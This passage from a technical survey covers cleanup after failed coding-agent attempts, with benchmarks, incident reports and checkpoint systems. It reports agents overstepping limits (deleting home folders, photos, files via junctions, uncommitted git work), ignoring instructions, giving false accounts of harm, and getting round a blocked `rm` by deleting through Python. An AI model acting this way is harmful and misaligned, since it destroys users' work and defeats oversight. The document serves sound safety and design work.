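| The edits and the full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |

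The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of leftover files. A stronger model did 4.0 to 6.8 points worse when it started from a weaker model's unfinished edits than from a clean start, while a weaker model did 6.3 to 11.8 points better with a stronger model's edits. Including the history as well made both effects larger. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second model received a message to continue the earlier work, which discouraged it from starting over.

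For the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work and restarting with the stronger model was also cheaper. Restarting cost an average of $0.90 per task, including the money spent on the discarded work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history. For the GPT pair, restarting cost more than continuing ($0.51 compared with $0.36) but raised the share of tasks solved by 16 percentage points.

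These figures come from handoffs between weaker and stronger models, so they don't transfer directly to an agent that abandons its own attempt. They do apply when a user gives up on a cheap model and passes the project to a better one, which should usually start from clean files.

*ContinuityBench* tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on a wider range of work, including customer service and everyday apps as well as the terminal. When the agents were interrupted partway through tasks and restarted from the live state of the environment, average success fell from 41.7% to 28.0%. They did better with a structured summary alone than with the summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings. That is not far from an even split, but it shows that more history can hurt even when nobody has labelled the earlier work a failure.

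KC and Budathoki read individual runs and found reasons why a record sometimes misleads. A short note may leave out the exact test command that the next agent needs, and a long log can hide the useful evidence among failed attempts. An agent may also trust its predecessor's wrong diagnosis instead of checking it. The mixed results are a reason not to treat a log as a substitute for cleanup.

Starting over has a cost of its own, because a failed run can contain real progress. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, let agents go back to saved states of the whole machine and try again from there. This improved results mainly where the progress lay outside the repository, in databases and running services. In the checkout case, the rented copy of the staging database might be worth keeping for the next idea even though the first use of it led nowhere. (Graviet works at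 Daytona, whose snapshots the study used.)

### Clutter and broken code

Many leftovers, such as an unused function or a few debug lines, don't break the program. The best evidence about such clutter comes from *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* by Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in tidiness. Agents created three pairs by making a clean repository worse, through duplicated code, dead code and merged functions, and the other three by tidying a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in both the clean and the messy version, 660 runs in all.

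The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the tidy repositories and 92.1% in the messy ones, so tidiness made no real difference to success. It did save some effort, since in the tidy repositories the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The saving in tokens is small compared with ordinary variation. Among ten runs of one task on one version of the code, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Agents used more tokens on the tidy version in 11 of the 27 tasks meant to reveal a difference. The messy repositories were also far messier than a single abandoned attempt would make them. One had 2,825 violations of the tidiness rules, compared with 94 in its tidy counterpart. Trivedi and Schmitt work at SonarSource, which makes the program that counted the violations,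 though their finding about success gives no reason to buy it.

Code that fails its tests is a more serious problem. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) follows agents through a series of changes to the same repository, each built on the agents' earlier ones. In 1,349 of 1,996 later changes (68%), the agent started from code that already failed earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and they also did worse on the new task. Inherited code that still passed the earlier tests was as good a starting point as code by human developers, as far as the study could measure.

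This suggests that if the agent in the checkout case has time for only one cleanup task in the project folder, it should remove the half-finished edits that break the checkout code, because the next agent may build on them. Removing `load_test.py` can wait. Neither study tested the effects of forgotten servers or database columns, which can cause trouble even when the code is unchanged.

### The burden on the machine

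Most of the available evidence on disks, memory and processors comes from support forum posts. These show what can go wrong but not how often, because users whose machines work fine rarely post.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Its sandbox redirects the caches of build tools into a folder called `cursor-sandbox-cache`. In the thread *Cursor fills /tmp with ~2.9 GB cursor-sandbox-cache*, a Linux user found that this folder had taken up 2.9 of the 3.6 GB available for temporary files. Shell commands then failed with a "Disk quota exceeded" error, even though the main disk had 388 GB free. Cursor confirmed in a reply that the cache grows excessively and isn't cleaned up. Another user found 891 GB in the same folder on a 2 TB Mac.

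A single report, *Devcontainer `/tmp/cursor-sandbox-cache` grew to ~1.15 TB inside OrbStack/Docker writable layers*, describes the same cache in two containers, which are isolated environments for running software. The cache had reached 999 GB in one and 147 GB in the other. The model may have started a build, but the harness is responsible for these leftovers because it determined where the cache went and set no limit on its size.

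In *Possible memory leak with test command?*, the model and the harness both contributed to the leftover processes. Cursor's agent tested its work with Vitest, which can stay open and rerun the tests whenever a file changes. The test processes kept running and using memory after the conversations had ended. Cursor called this a known issue with the agent's background terminals. The user fixed the problem by adding a command that runs the tests once and having the agent use it. Nothing would have been left running if the model had chosen such a command itself or the harness had closed its terminals.

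Harnesses also start helper programs without instruction from the model. Many harnesses reach outside tools through MCP servers, small programs that follow a common standard for connecting models to tools. In *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart*, Aniket_B restarted Cursor five times and counted 42 orphaned processes, which are processes that keep running after the program that started them has exited. Cursor confirmed the fault. In *MCP server process leak*, another Cursor user reported that the leak used roughly 3 to 5 GB of memory after three days.

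Google's coding tool Antigravity seems to have a similar problem. According to one report, *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, each conversation leaves its MCP servers running until the machine runs out of memory. In another, *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user describes processes that keep the processor busy after the agent's tests have finished. The user saw this with two Gemini models and with Claude Opus 4.6, which suggests that the harness is the cause.

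Even the records that could help with cleanup take up space. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a user reports that the harness's logging constantly fills the disk. This is a single report, though it links to a similar one by someone else. In *pack eating up disk space*, Cursor confirms that the snapshots behind its undo function have no size limit. It advises deleting them by hand, which frees the space but removes the saved checkpoints.

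Training models to clean up would do little about most of these cases, because the harness created the leftovers. The Vitest processes are the exception. Harness developers could prevent much of the rest with size limits, expiry dates and a routine that stops every helper process when a session ends.

An agent should stop whatever is running in a temporary worktree before removing it. In *Lancetta how-to #6*, Fazioli (2026), who makes a program that removes leftover processes, describes a single Mac on which Codex had left 28 background processes holding 2.68 GB of memory. The processes belonged to 14 groups, each started for a particular folder, and 12 of those folders no longer existed. According to Fazioli, deleting a folder before the session ends also deletes the information the harness needs to shut the processes down.

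## When cleaning up destroys something

Leaving a failed attempt in place can mislead the next agent or fill a disk, but removing it carelessly can do more harm. Over-deletion is cleanup that removes or reverts something the agent did not create or that is still needed. How often it happens and how much it destroys determine q and H, the two terms that count against removal in the rule for deciding whether to remove a leftover.

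In August 2026, a developer reported asking Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It mistook the developer's profile folder for the misplaced backup and deleted it with `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It then replied, "Sorry, typo." The agent seems to have been using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `/c/Users/` is another name for `C:\Users\`.

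Cleanup is riskier than most of an agent's work because its commands are designed to delete things. An agent can rewrite a bad function after a test fails, but it may not be able to recover a folder it deleted by mistake, because deletion from the command line usually bypasses the Trash or Recycle Bin. A recursive command also puts everything below the path it receives at risk. In the checkout case, deleting `load_test.py` by its full path can remove at most one file, while a mistake in an `rm -rf` command can delete the whole project. Cleanup also often comes late in a session, when the harness may already have compacted the conversation that described what the agent made.

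### What users have reported

The largest collection of such accidents is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues account for 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They manually reviewed 100 reports to define their categories, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its labels by hand.

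The collection contains 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. The table covers the incidents and attacks. Each row leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | wrote to files wrongly 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where the harm occurred | outside the project 42% |
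| How the agent reacted | carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| What the user could recover | everything, easily 31%; everything, with substantial effort 29%; only part 17%; nothing 23% |

Like the forum posts about full disks, these reports don't show how often things go wrong, and users may blame an agent for what another program did. The figures are more useful for understanding what happens after a mistake. An agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't stop a deletion halfway or mention it in its closing message, so users can't rely on the agent to report the damage.

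Many of Zhong and colleagues' cases involve cleanup, though they don't count it separately. One user asked GitHub Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. The user had stated almost word for word the rule that an agent should remove only what it created, so stating the rule doesn't guarantee that an agent applies it correctly. In 38 of the 290 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context during a long session.

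An agent can follow the rule and still destroy something of value. In one report, Claude changed an audio generation script so that it automatically deleted 50 vocal samples the user had selected over seven sessions. A program had made the files, but the valuable part was the user's selection, which would not have appeared in a record of who created each file.

### Assumptions that nobody checked

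In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday work on a computer, to organise his wife's desktop. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that he had given it permission to delete temporary Office files. The agent instead deleted a folder with over 15,000 family photos from the previous 15 years. (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the event to 7 February.)

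Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The photos weren't in the Trash, and neither the Mac's backup program nor ordinary recovery tools could find them. Apple support then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he used it to restore the photos.

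On a Mac or Linux machine, an agent that believes a directory is empty can remove it with `rmdir`, which fails if there is anything inside. `rm -rf` deletes the directory along with any contents, so files are lost if the agent is wrong. Zhong and colleagues include a report of a user who asked Claude to remove a directory only if it was empty. Claude ran `rm -rf` on it anyway and deleted files that had no duplicates.

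Copying files before deleting them is safer only if the copies are intact. In another Cowork case from the same collection, the agent copied a folder of iCloud documents and then deleted the originals. The copies were zero-byte placeholders, and 110 legal documents were lost. Checking the copies' sizes before deleting the originals would have revealed the problem.

### Links that lead out of the folder

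In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. All the coverage comes from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer available. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that no one has independently confirmed the number of files lost.

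The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. It completed ten of eleven tasks. The last was to rebuild the mirror, a copy of the project's files used for testing fixes. Antipov reports that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The agent destroyed the project while deleting this test environment, which it had reason to remove.

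The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder entry that redirects to a folder elsewhere on the disk, much like a symbolic link on Linux or a Mac. Developers use links in test copies to avoid duplicating large data folders. But a program that opens a junction gets the contents of the real folder, so if it deletes the files in every folder it finds in the mirror, it will also delete files that were never in the mirror. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* likewise attributes the loss to the agent treating the junctions as ordinary folders.

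The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also deleted files in the `.git` folder, where git keeps a project's history. InternetUA reports that git's index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but the files' contents were gone. The developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

A provenance record wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have correctly listed the mirror as disposable. The mistake was in how the script deleted it. The script should have checked whether each entry was a link and, if so, removed the link without following it. On Linux, `rm -rf` does this for symbolic links inside a folder, but an agent's one-off script may not.

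The case also shows a limit of the advice to work in a disposable copy. A copy protects the original only if it contains no links back to it, or if whoever deletes the copy handles those links properly. Zhong and colleagues list an earlier case in which Claude Code was removing git worktrees from a project that used pnpm, a package manager that relies on links. Claude Code followed the links, which were directory junctions, and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

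### Paths that change their meaning

A shell can change a path before passing it to a command. Many shells, for example, replace an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home folder. If a faulty command creates a folder literally named `~` inside a project, the obvious way to remove it, `rm -rf ~`, deletes the home folder instead. Quoting the name or writing `./~` avoids this. The collection of 290 reports contains two such cases, and in one, Claude had created the stray folder itself.

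An agent can also include the user's home folder in a cleanup command by accident. After Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis, which traced the loss to the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets are folders with ordinary project names, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder.

Names that an agent defines for itself can cause the same damage. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Sottiaux said the deletions mostly occurred when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox. Most often, the model had tried to point `$HOME`, which normally holds the home folder's path, to a temporary directory, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen when the new definition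 applies in one shell but not in the next, so the cleanup command uses the old value. A fresh name such as `$SCRATCH_DIR` would at least not refer to the home folder if the definition were lost. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributed another such loss to a "variable collision".

The target of a relative path depends on the shell's current folder. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell was no longer in the expected folder. The agent then ran `rm -rf *` in the project's main folder instead of `Builds/Xcode`. That command deletes nearly everything in the current folder. Using the build folder's full path would have made the command safe to run from anywhere.

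On Windows, a command may pass through several programs that each interpret quotation marks differently. *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows* describes a Codex cleanup that should have deleted a small temporary folder but apparently deleted the entire workspace. The command went from Codex's tool through PowerShell and the older command interpreter `cmd` to `rmdir`. According to the report, the most plausible explanation is that the folder's name was lost along the way, so `rmdir` acted on the workspace itself. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor user blames broken quoting for a command that was meant to remove one plug-in folder but started deleting from the top of the `D:` drive.

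Such dramatic slips are a minority of the reported failures, so better quoting would prevent only some of the damage. Zhong and colleagues attribute 27 reports to incorrect tool use, 50 to the model going beyond the scope of its task, and 76 to the model pursuing the wrong goal. Some reports fall into more than one category, and the counts include misuse other than deletion.

### Git commands that discard the user's edits

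An agent can also delete too much without removing any files. Commands such as `git restore .` and `git reset --hard` are tempting after an abandoned attempt because they remove all of the agent's edits at once, but they also remove the user's uncommitted edits, as with the config file in the checkout case.

In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Codex, running GPT-5.2, discarded a user's unrelated edits to produce a "clean" set of changes for review. In another, `git restore .` erased hours of work. In a third, a user had several instances of Claude Code working at once, and one ran `git reset --hard` in the main working folder, destroying two days of uncommitted work. Claude Code also once dropped a stash holding three days of set-aside work, although the project's written instructions prohibited the command.

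In such cases, the agent may not be malicious or even careless. A clean working tree is a common goal, and some instructions explicitly require one. But `git status` can show that a file has changed, not who changed it. An agent can later distinguish existing edits from its own if it checks for uncommitted edits before it starts and, with the user's permission, commits or copies them.

### Filters that match commands

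Many harnesses check each shell command against a list of dangerous patterns and, if it matches, block it or ask the user for approval. Zhong and colleagues found that such filters contributed to 52 of the 290 reports because they check a command's text, not its effect. Blocking `rm` doesn't block `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. In one case, Codex blocked `rm` and `git reset` even with full access, and the agent deleted files through a Python library instead.

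A filter helps even less when a script does the deleting. In the junction case, the command that started the cleanup script may not have contained any word for deletion, and checking the command alone couldn't have revealed that the mirror held 614 links to live files.

Asking the user has similar limits. An approval prompt normally shows the command, which may be a long line of code or the name of a script. In one report, a Codex prompt displayed only the part before the first `&&`, which joins one command to the next, so the user couldn't see what else they were approving. Users who face hundreds of prompts may also stop reading them or turn them off. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the reports. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

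A safety check may prevent an agent from stopping a deletion. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes a Claude Code cleanup in which the agent noticed that files were vanishing and tried to kill the process, but a safety classifier blocked it twice. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but the failure is plausible because killing a process is itself destructive.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that protection should depend on what happens to files. They built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

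### Old code in an unfamiliar project

Accident reports can't show how often agents judge correctly what to remove. *RepoClean*, the benchmark about old unused code, tests this under controlled conditions. The researchers took 34 popular Python projects and restored code that developers had deleted. They kept only cases where restoring it made at least one passing test file fail. That gave them 200 tasks, with an average of 257 lines to remove across about 16 files. Seven models each had up to an hour per task to find and remove the obsolete code without breaking anything else. The models couldn't see the tests used for grading.

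| Model | Tasks on which all tests passed (%) | Obsolete lines removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5 | 71.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5 | 70.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0 | 14.3 |

Most models removed well over half of the obsolete code, but even the best solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. In 12.4% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent had deleted at least 90% of the lines it was supposed to delete.

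The second column doesn't count lines that the agent should have left alone, so regressions, meaning test files that passed before the cleanup and failed after it, are better evidence of over-deletion. Only 113 of the tasks had any passing test files at the start, which makes 791 runs across the seven models. Regressions occurred in 115 of these runs, or about 15%. In 72 of the 115, the agent had also repaired at least one failing test file, so fixing some files didn't guarantee that the others still worked. A typical run involves deleting many lines, so the chance that any single deletion is wrong must be much lower than 15%.

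Agents sometimes kept code they should have removed and sometimes removed code that was still needed. In Jedi, a code-completion library, DeepSeek kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and wrote a new method to go with it. In explainshell, a tool that explains shell commands, Kimi deleted a method that the current version still needed. It then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the researchers' tests failed because the method was missing. A useful check after cleanup has to confirm that what remains still works, not just that the deletion succeeded.

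The models also cleaned up much less when nobody asked them to. On a subset of 40 tasks, the researchers replaced the cleanup instruction with a general request to repair the project. The share of obsolete lines that three models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, to between 22% and 37%. Their repair scores changed much less, so the models were often getting tests to pass without removing the old code.

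These tasks are harder than removing one's own leftovers. The researchers deleted the projects' git history and gave every file the same modification time, so the agents had no record of which code was old. An agent that has just abandoned an attempt can consult its conversation or compare the files with an earlier version. Its own code is also an hour old, and little else is likely to depend on it, whereas the obsolete code in *RepoClean* was spread through projects with years of history. The low scores are therefore more relevant to an agent that opens a folder after someone else's session has crashed and finds unexplained code with no record of where it came from. They are not an estimate of how often agents fail to clean up after themselves.

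## Checkpoints and sandboxes for files and processes

An agent that works in a disposable copy of the project can keep the changes that succeed and discard the rest, without sorting its leftovers from the user's files. How much this helps depends on what the copy includes. A copy of the project folder doesn't protect a Python environment stored elsewhere, and deleting the copy doesn't stop a server the agent started.

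### From a git branch to saved memory

The simplest option is a git branch. If the agent commits its work to a new branch and then switches back, git returns the committed files to their earlier versions. It leaves untracked files where they are, so `load_test.py` stays in the folder unless the agent committed it. The branch also stays until someone deletes it.

A git worktree puts the branch in its own folder, so the agent's edits never reach the developer's copy of `config/app.yaml`. Deleting the worktree removes the script and the edited config file together but leaves the branch. Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains untracked files or uncommitted edits unless the command includes `--force`. This protects unsaved work, but most abandoned attempts will need the flag. Zhong and colleagues note that git also misses files outside the repository and files covered by the project's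 ignore rules. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

Copy-on-write layers can cover the whole disk. The original files form a read-only lower layer, with an empty layer on top. When the agent changes a file, the system puts a changed copy in the top layer. When the agent deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the original. The two layers appear to programs as a single set of files. Deleting the top layer discards the attempt, and merging it into the original files keeps the attempt. OverlayFS, which is part of Linux, works this way. But a layer holds only files, so the Redis server keeps running after the layer is deleted.

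A container or a virtual machine holds processes as well as files. A virtual machine emulates an entire computer, while a container shares the host's operating system but has its own view of files and processes. Deleting either one stops everything running inside it. A container protects the developer's files only if it has its own copy of them. If it has direct access to the developer's folder, as many do, the agent's edits remain after the container is deleted.

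Containers and virtual machines can also return to an earlier state. Docker's `commit` command saves a container's files but not its running programs, so those have to start again. CRIU, a Linux tool, avoids the restart by writing a program's memory and its list of open files to disk, from which it can later rebuild the running program. Some virtual machine snapshots include memory too.

The table shows what each method does to the five local leftovers in the checkout case and to any program that was running before the attempt. It assumes that the container or virtual machine has its own copy of the repository.

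| Method | Script | Config lines | Branch `try-cache` | Redis library | Redis server | Earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git branch | stays unless committed | stay unless committed | stays | stays | keeps running | keep running |
| Git worktree | gone | never reach the developer's file | stays | stays, unless the worktree has its own Python environment | keeps running | keep running |
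| Copy-on-write layer over the whole disk | gone | never reach the developer's file | gone | gone | keeps running | keep running |
| Container or virtual machine, files only | gone | never reach the developer's file | gone | gone | stops | have to restart |
| Container or virtual machine, with saved memory | gone | never reach the developer's file | gone | gone | stops | continue from the checkpoint |

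Saved memory therefore isn't needed to remove the Redis server. It is useful when the agent wants to keep a running process, such as a test server that took ten minutes to load its data. None of the methods affects the three leftovers outside the machine.

### Restoring files, processes and the conversation together

In the checkout case, a test server might have loaded the caching code during the first attempt. If the harness restores only the files, the server still has that code in memory, because Python programs normally load a module once and keep it. The agent would then be testing code it had already abandoned. If the harness restores only the process, a server from before the attempt resumes with files from after it, and its information about those files may be wrong.

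DeltaBox, which Dong and colleagues first described in May 2026, saves files and processes as a pair. It makes each checkpoint between two actions, when no file is half-written. To save the files, it freezes the current top layer and adds an empty one above it, so later edits can't alter the saved state. To save the processes, it duplicates the worker, the program inside the sandbox that carries out the agent's actions, and keeps the suspended duplicate as a template. Making a template takes only milliseconds because it shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. In the background, DeltaBox also uses CRIU to write memory changed since the last checkpoint to disk.

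To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current worker, switches to the saved set of file layers and makes a new worker from the template. The new worker receives no commands until the last two steps are complete. Templates take up memory, so DeltaBox can limit how many it keeps. If it has dropped the template it needs, it rebuilds the worker from disk and loads each piece of memory when the worker first uses it. It also uses this slower method if other processes were running at the checkpoint, such as a Redis server the agent had left in the background.

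Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, and with a method that copies the files and then reruns the agent's earlier commands. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| System | Saving a checkpoint | Restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| DeltaBox, from disk | 10.83 | 9.29 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
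| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| Copying files and repeating commands | 313, once per run | 14,221 |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the model is producing its next response, so the agent doesn't have to wait. Saving is fast because little changes between steps. In these tests, a step changed an average of 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data.

The tests replayed recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified, each with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, while DeltaBox added 1% to 2%. Most agents go back to a checkpoint far less often. In the checkout case, one checkpoint and one restore for each of the two abandoned attempts would take a total of about three seconds with E2B. Restoring in milliseconds matters for search, but any agent that goes back needs its files and processes to match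 each other.

Fast restores also make it practical to clean up after routine steps. DeltaBox can save a checkpoint before a test run, record the result and then restore the checkpoint, which removes the caches and temporary files the tests left behind.

The conversation also has to match the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets an agent return both its conversation and its project folder to an earlier step, with a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% when it could only carry on, and in 87.8% when it could go back. Rewinding only the conversation lowered success to 43.9%, which is worse than never going back. Rewinding only the files gave 65.9%.

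The benchmark favours rewinding, because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a more general set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts gave 70.8%.

One task shows why it can be better to go back partway than to start over. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, including six that were broken on purpose. An agent that could only continue from its current state used a wrong setting that overwrote the six files, and the replacements it later made didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back each time, but lost its finished repairs and still hadn't completed the task after 26 restarts. An agent with AgentRewind used the same wrong setting, but then returned to just before the faulty command, kept its repairs and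 finished the task.

### Changes that wait for the user's approval

DeltaBox and AgentRewind let an agent return to an earlier state, but they don't let the user inspect changes before those changes reach the real files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to allow this. It sits on top of the computer's whole filesystem, and the agent runs its commands inside it. The agent sees the user's real files, but its changes go to a staging area, and it can't commit them itself. At the end, the user gets a list of what the agent created, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to commit the changes.

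After each command, YoloFS also takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent rejects the result, it can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the undone changes in a journal, so the agent can return to an attempt that it abandoned too soon, and the user can see what the agent tried. By contrast, a rollback in the storage system ZFS discards everything after the restored snapshot.

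Staging can't undo the reading of a password or a private key. YoloFS therefore lets the user set a rule for each path, and it can pause a command that tries to open a protected file and ask for permission. The user decides whether to allow access to a named file, without having to work out what a long command might do.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command had a harmful side effect. For example, a code checker deleted source files, and a formatting script deleted documentation. In some tasks the agent could read the script first, while in others the harm was hidden behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was not told to look for damage.

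With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one task, it remarked after running the code checker that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the earlier state. In the other 3 tasks, it accepted the changes because they looked like part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The user could still reject these changes because YoloFS had only staged them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. Codex asked the user every time because its sandbox had blocked the command, but it didn't tell the user what the command would do.

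These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so two missing files were easy to notice. A real build can change thousands of files, and both the user and the agent would find it harder to spot a harmful change in a list that long.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each with a single file operation such as reading, moving or deleting. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of them and needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Codex did just as well without YoloFS, completing 100% of the tasks with an average of 0.4 responses each.

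YoloFS handles only files, so rejecting the agent's changes in the checkout case would remove the first four leftovers but leave the Redis server running.

### What other designs save, and when

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a system designed for trying several approaches at once. Each approach gets its own branch, which is a copy-on-write view of the project. When one approach passes its tests, BranchFS applies that branch's changes to the original and invalidates the other branches. Creating a branch takes less than 0.35 milliseconds, whatever the size of the project. Because the first approach to pass isn't necessarily the best, an accompanying library can also run all of them and keep the one with the highest score.

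BranchFS alone doesn't control processes. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to the Linux kernel that would stop every process belonging to a rejected branch. They point out that the usual way of stopping a group of processes can miss some, because a process can leave its group. BranchFS is still a prototype. When Zhong and colleagues used it for work on the Linux kernel, it added more than two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

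Crab reduces the number of checkpoints by observing what each of an agent's turns does to the operating system and saving only what that turn requires. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Crab* that more than 75% of turns change nothing that a later recovery would need, since agents spend much of their time reading and searching. In an example from Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes, Crab skipped 87 of 100 Claude Code turns, saved only files after 5 and saved the full state after 8. Wu and colleagues report that restoring only the conversation led to a correct recovery in 8% of cases, compared with 100% for Crab. Running times were within 1.9% of those for fault-free runs.

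Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, saves a container's files and processes together and can also record how to undo changes to a remote service. It freezes the container while saving and accepts a checkpoint only if every part succeeds. In replays of recorded runs, it added 1% to the time for nine system administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software build tasks. Saving everything from scratch each time added 20% and 59%, respectively.

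A system can also avoid saving memory by restricting what the agent may do. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the whole disk of a virtual machine after each turn, for use in training. Its harness bans background processes, so everything worth keeping is on the disk when a turn ends. To go back, the system starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk. The ban makes checkpoints small and simple, but it would prevent an agent from leaving a Redis server running while it tested a cache.

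Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, an earlier design from December 2025, treats an agent's actions like database transactions, which either complete or have no effect. Its reported overhead is 14.5%. According to Dong and colleagues, its checkpoints take seconds and don't include process memory.

| System | Files it saves | Saves processes? | When it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
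| YoloFS | changes anywhere on the filesystem | no | after each command |
| BranchFS | the project folder | no | when a branch starts |
| DeltaBox | a managed task folder | yes | between actions |
| Crab | the sandbox | yes, when a turn changes them | after turns that change something |
| Planarian | the whole container | yes | on request, between tool calls |
| AgentRewind | the project folder | no | at each model decision |
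| SPROUT | the whole disk | no, the harness bans background processes | after each turn |
| Yan's sandbox | files changed through tool calls | no | around each transaction |

YoloFS is the closest fit for a developer who wants to keep unwanted changes out of a project, because it is the only one of these designs built around the user's review. An agent that depends on running servers needs DeltaBox, Crab or Planarian.

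### When it is safe to go back

Restoring a checkpoint can cause new mistakes if the agent has acted outside the sandbox since the checkpoint. In the checkout case, suppose the harness restores both the machine and the conversation to the point before the agent rented a database. The agent now has no record of the rental, so if it decides again that it needs to measure query times, it will rent a second database while the first still costs money.

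*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives general conditions for avoiding such mistakes. In its main example, an agent buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to one supplier, then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the harness checks only the restored files, the agent may ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

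Going back, splitting into branches or merging them is safe in their model if the harness can then limit the agent to a set of next steps that meets four conditions:

1. Every result that the task still requires remains possible, unless the agent has already achieved it or the person who required it has agreed to drop it.
2. Every step obeys the rules, taking into account what the harness has already authorised.
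3. The agent can never reach a point from which it can't finish the task.
4. At every point, each required result that is still open has an allowed way to finish.

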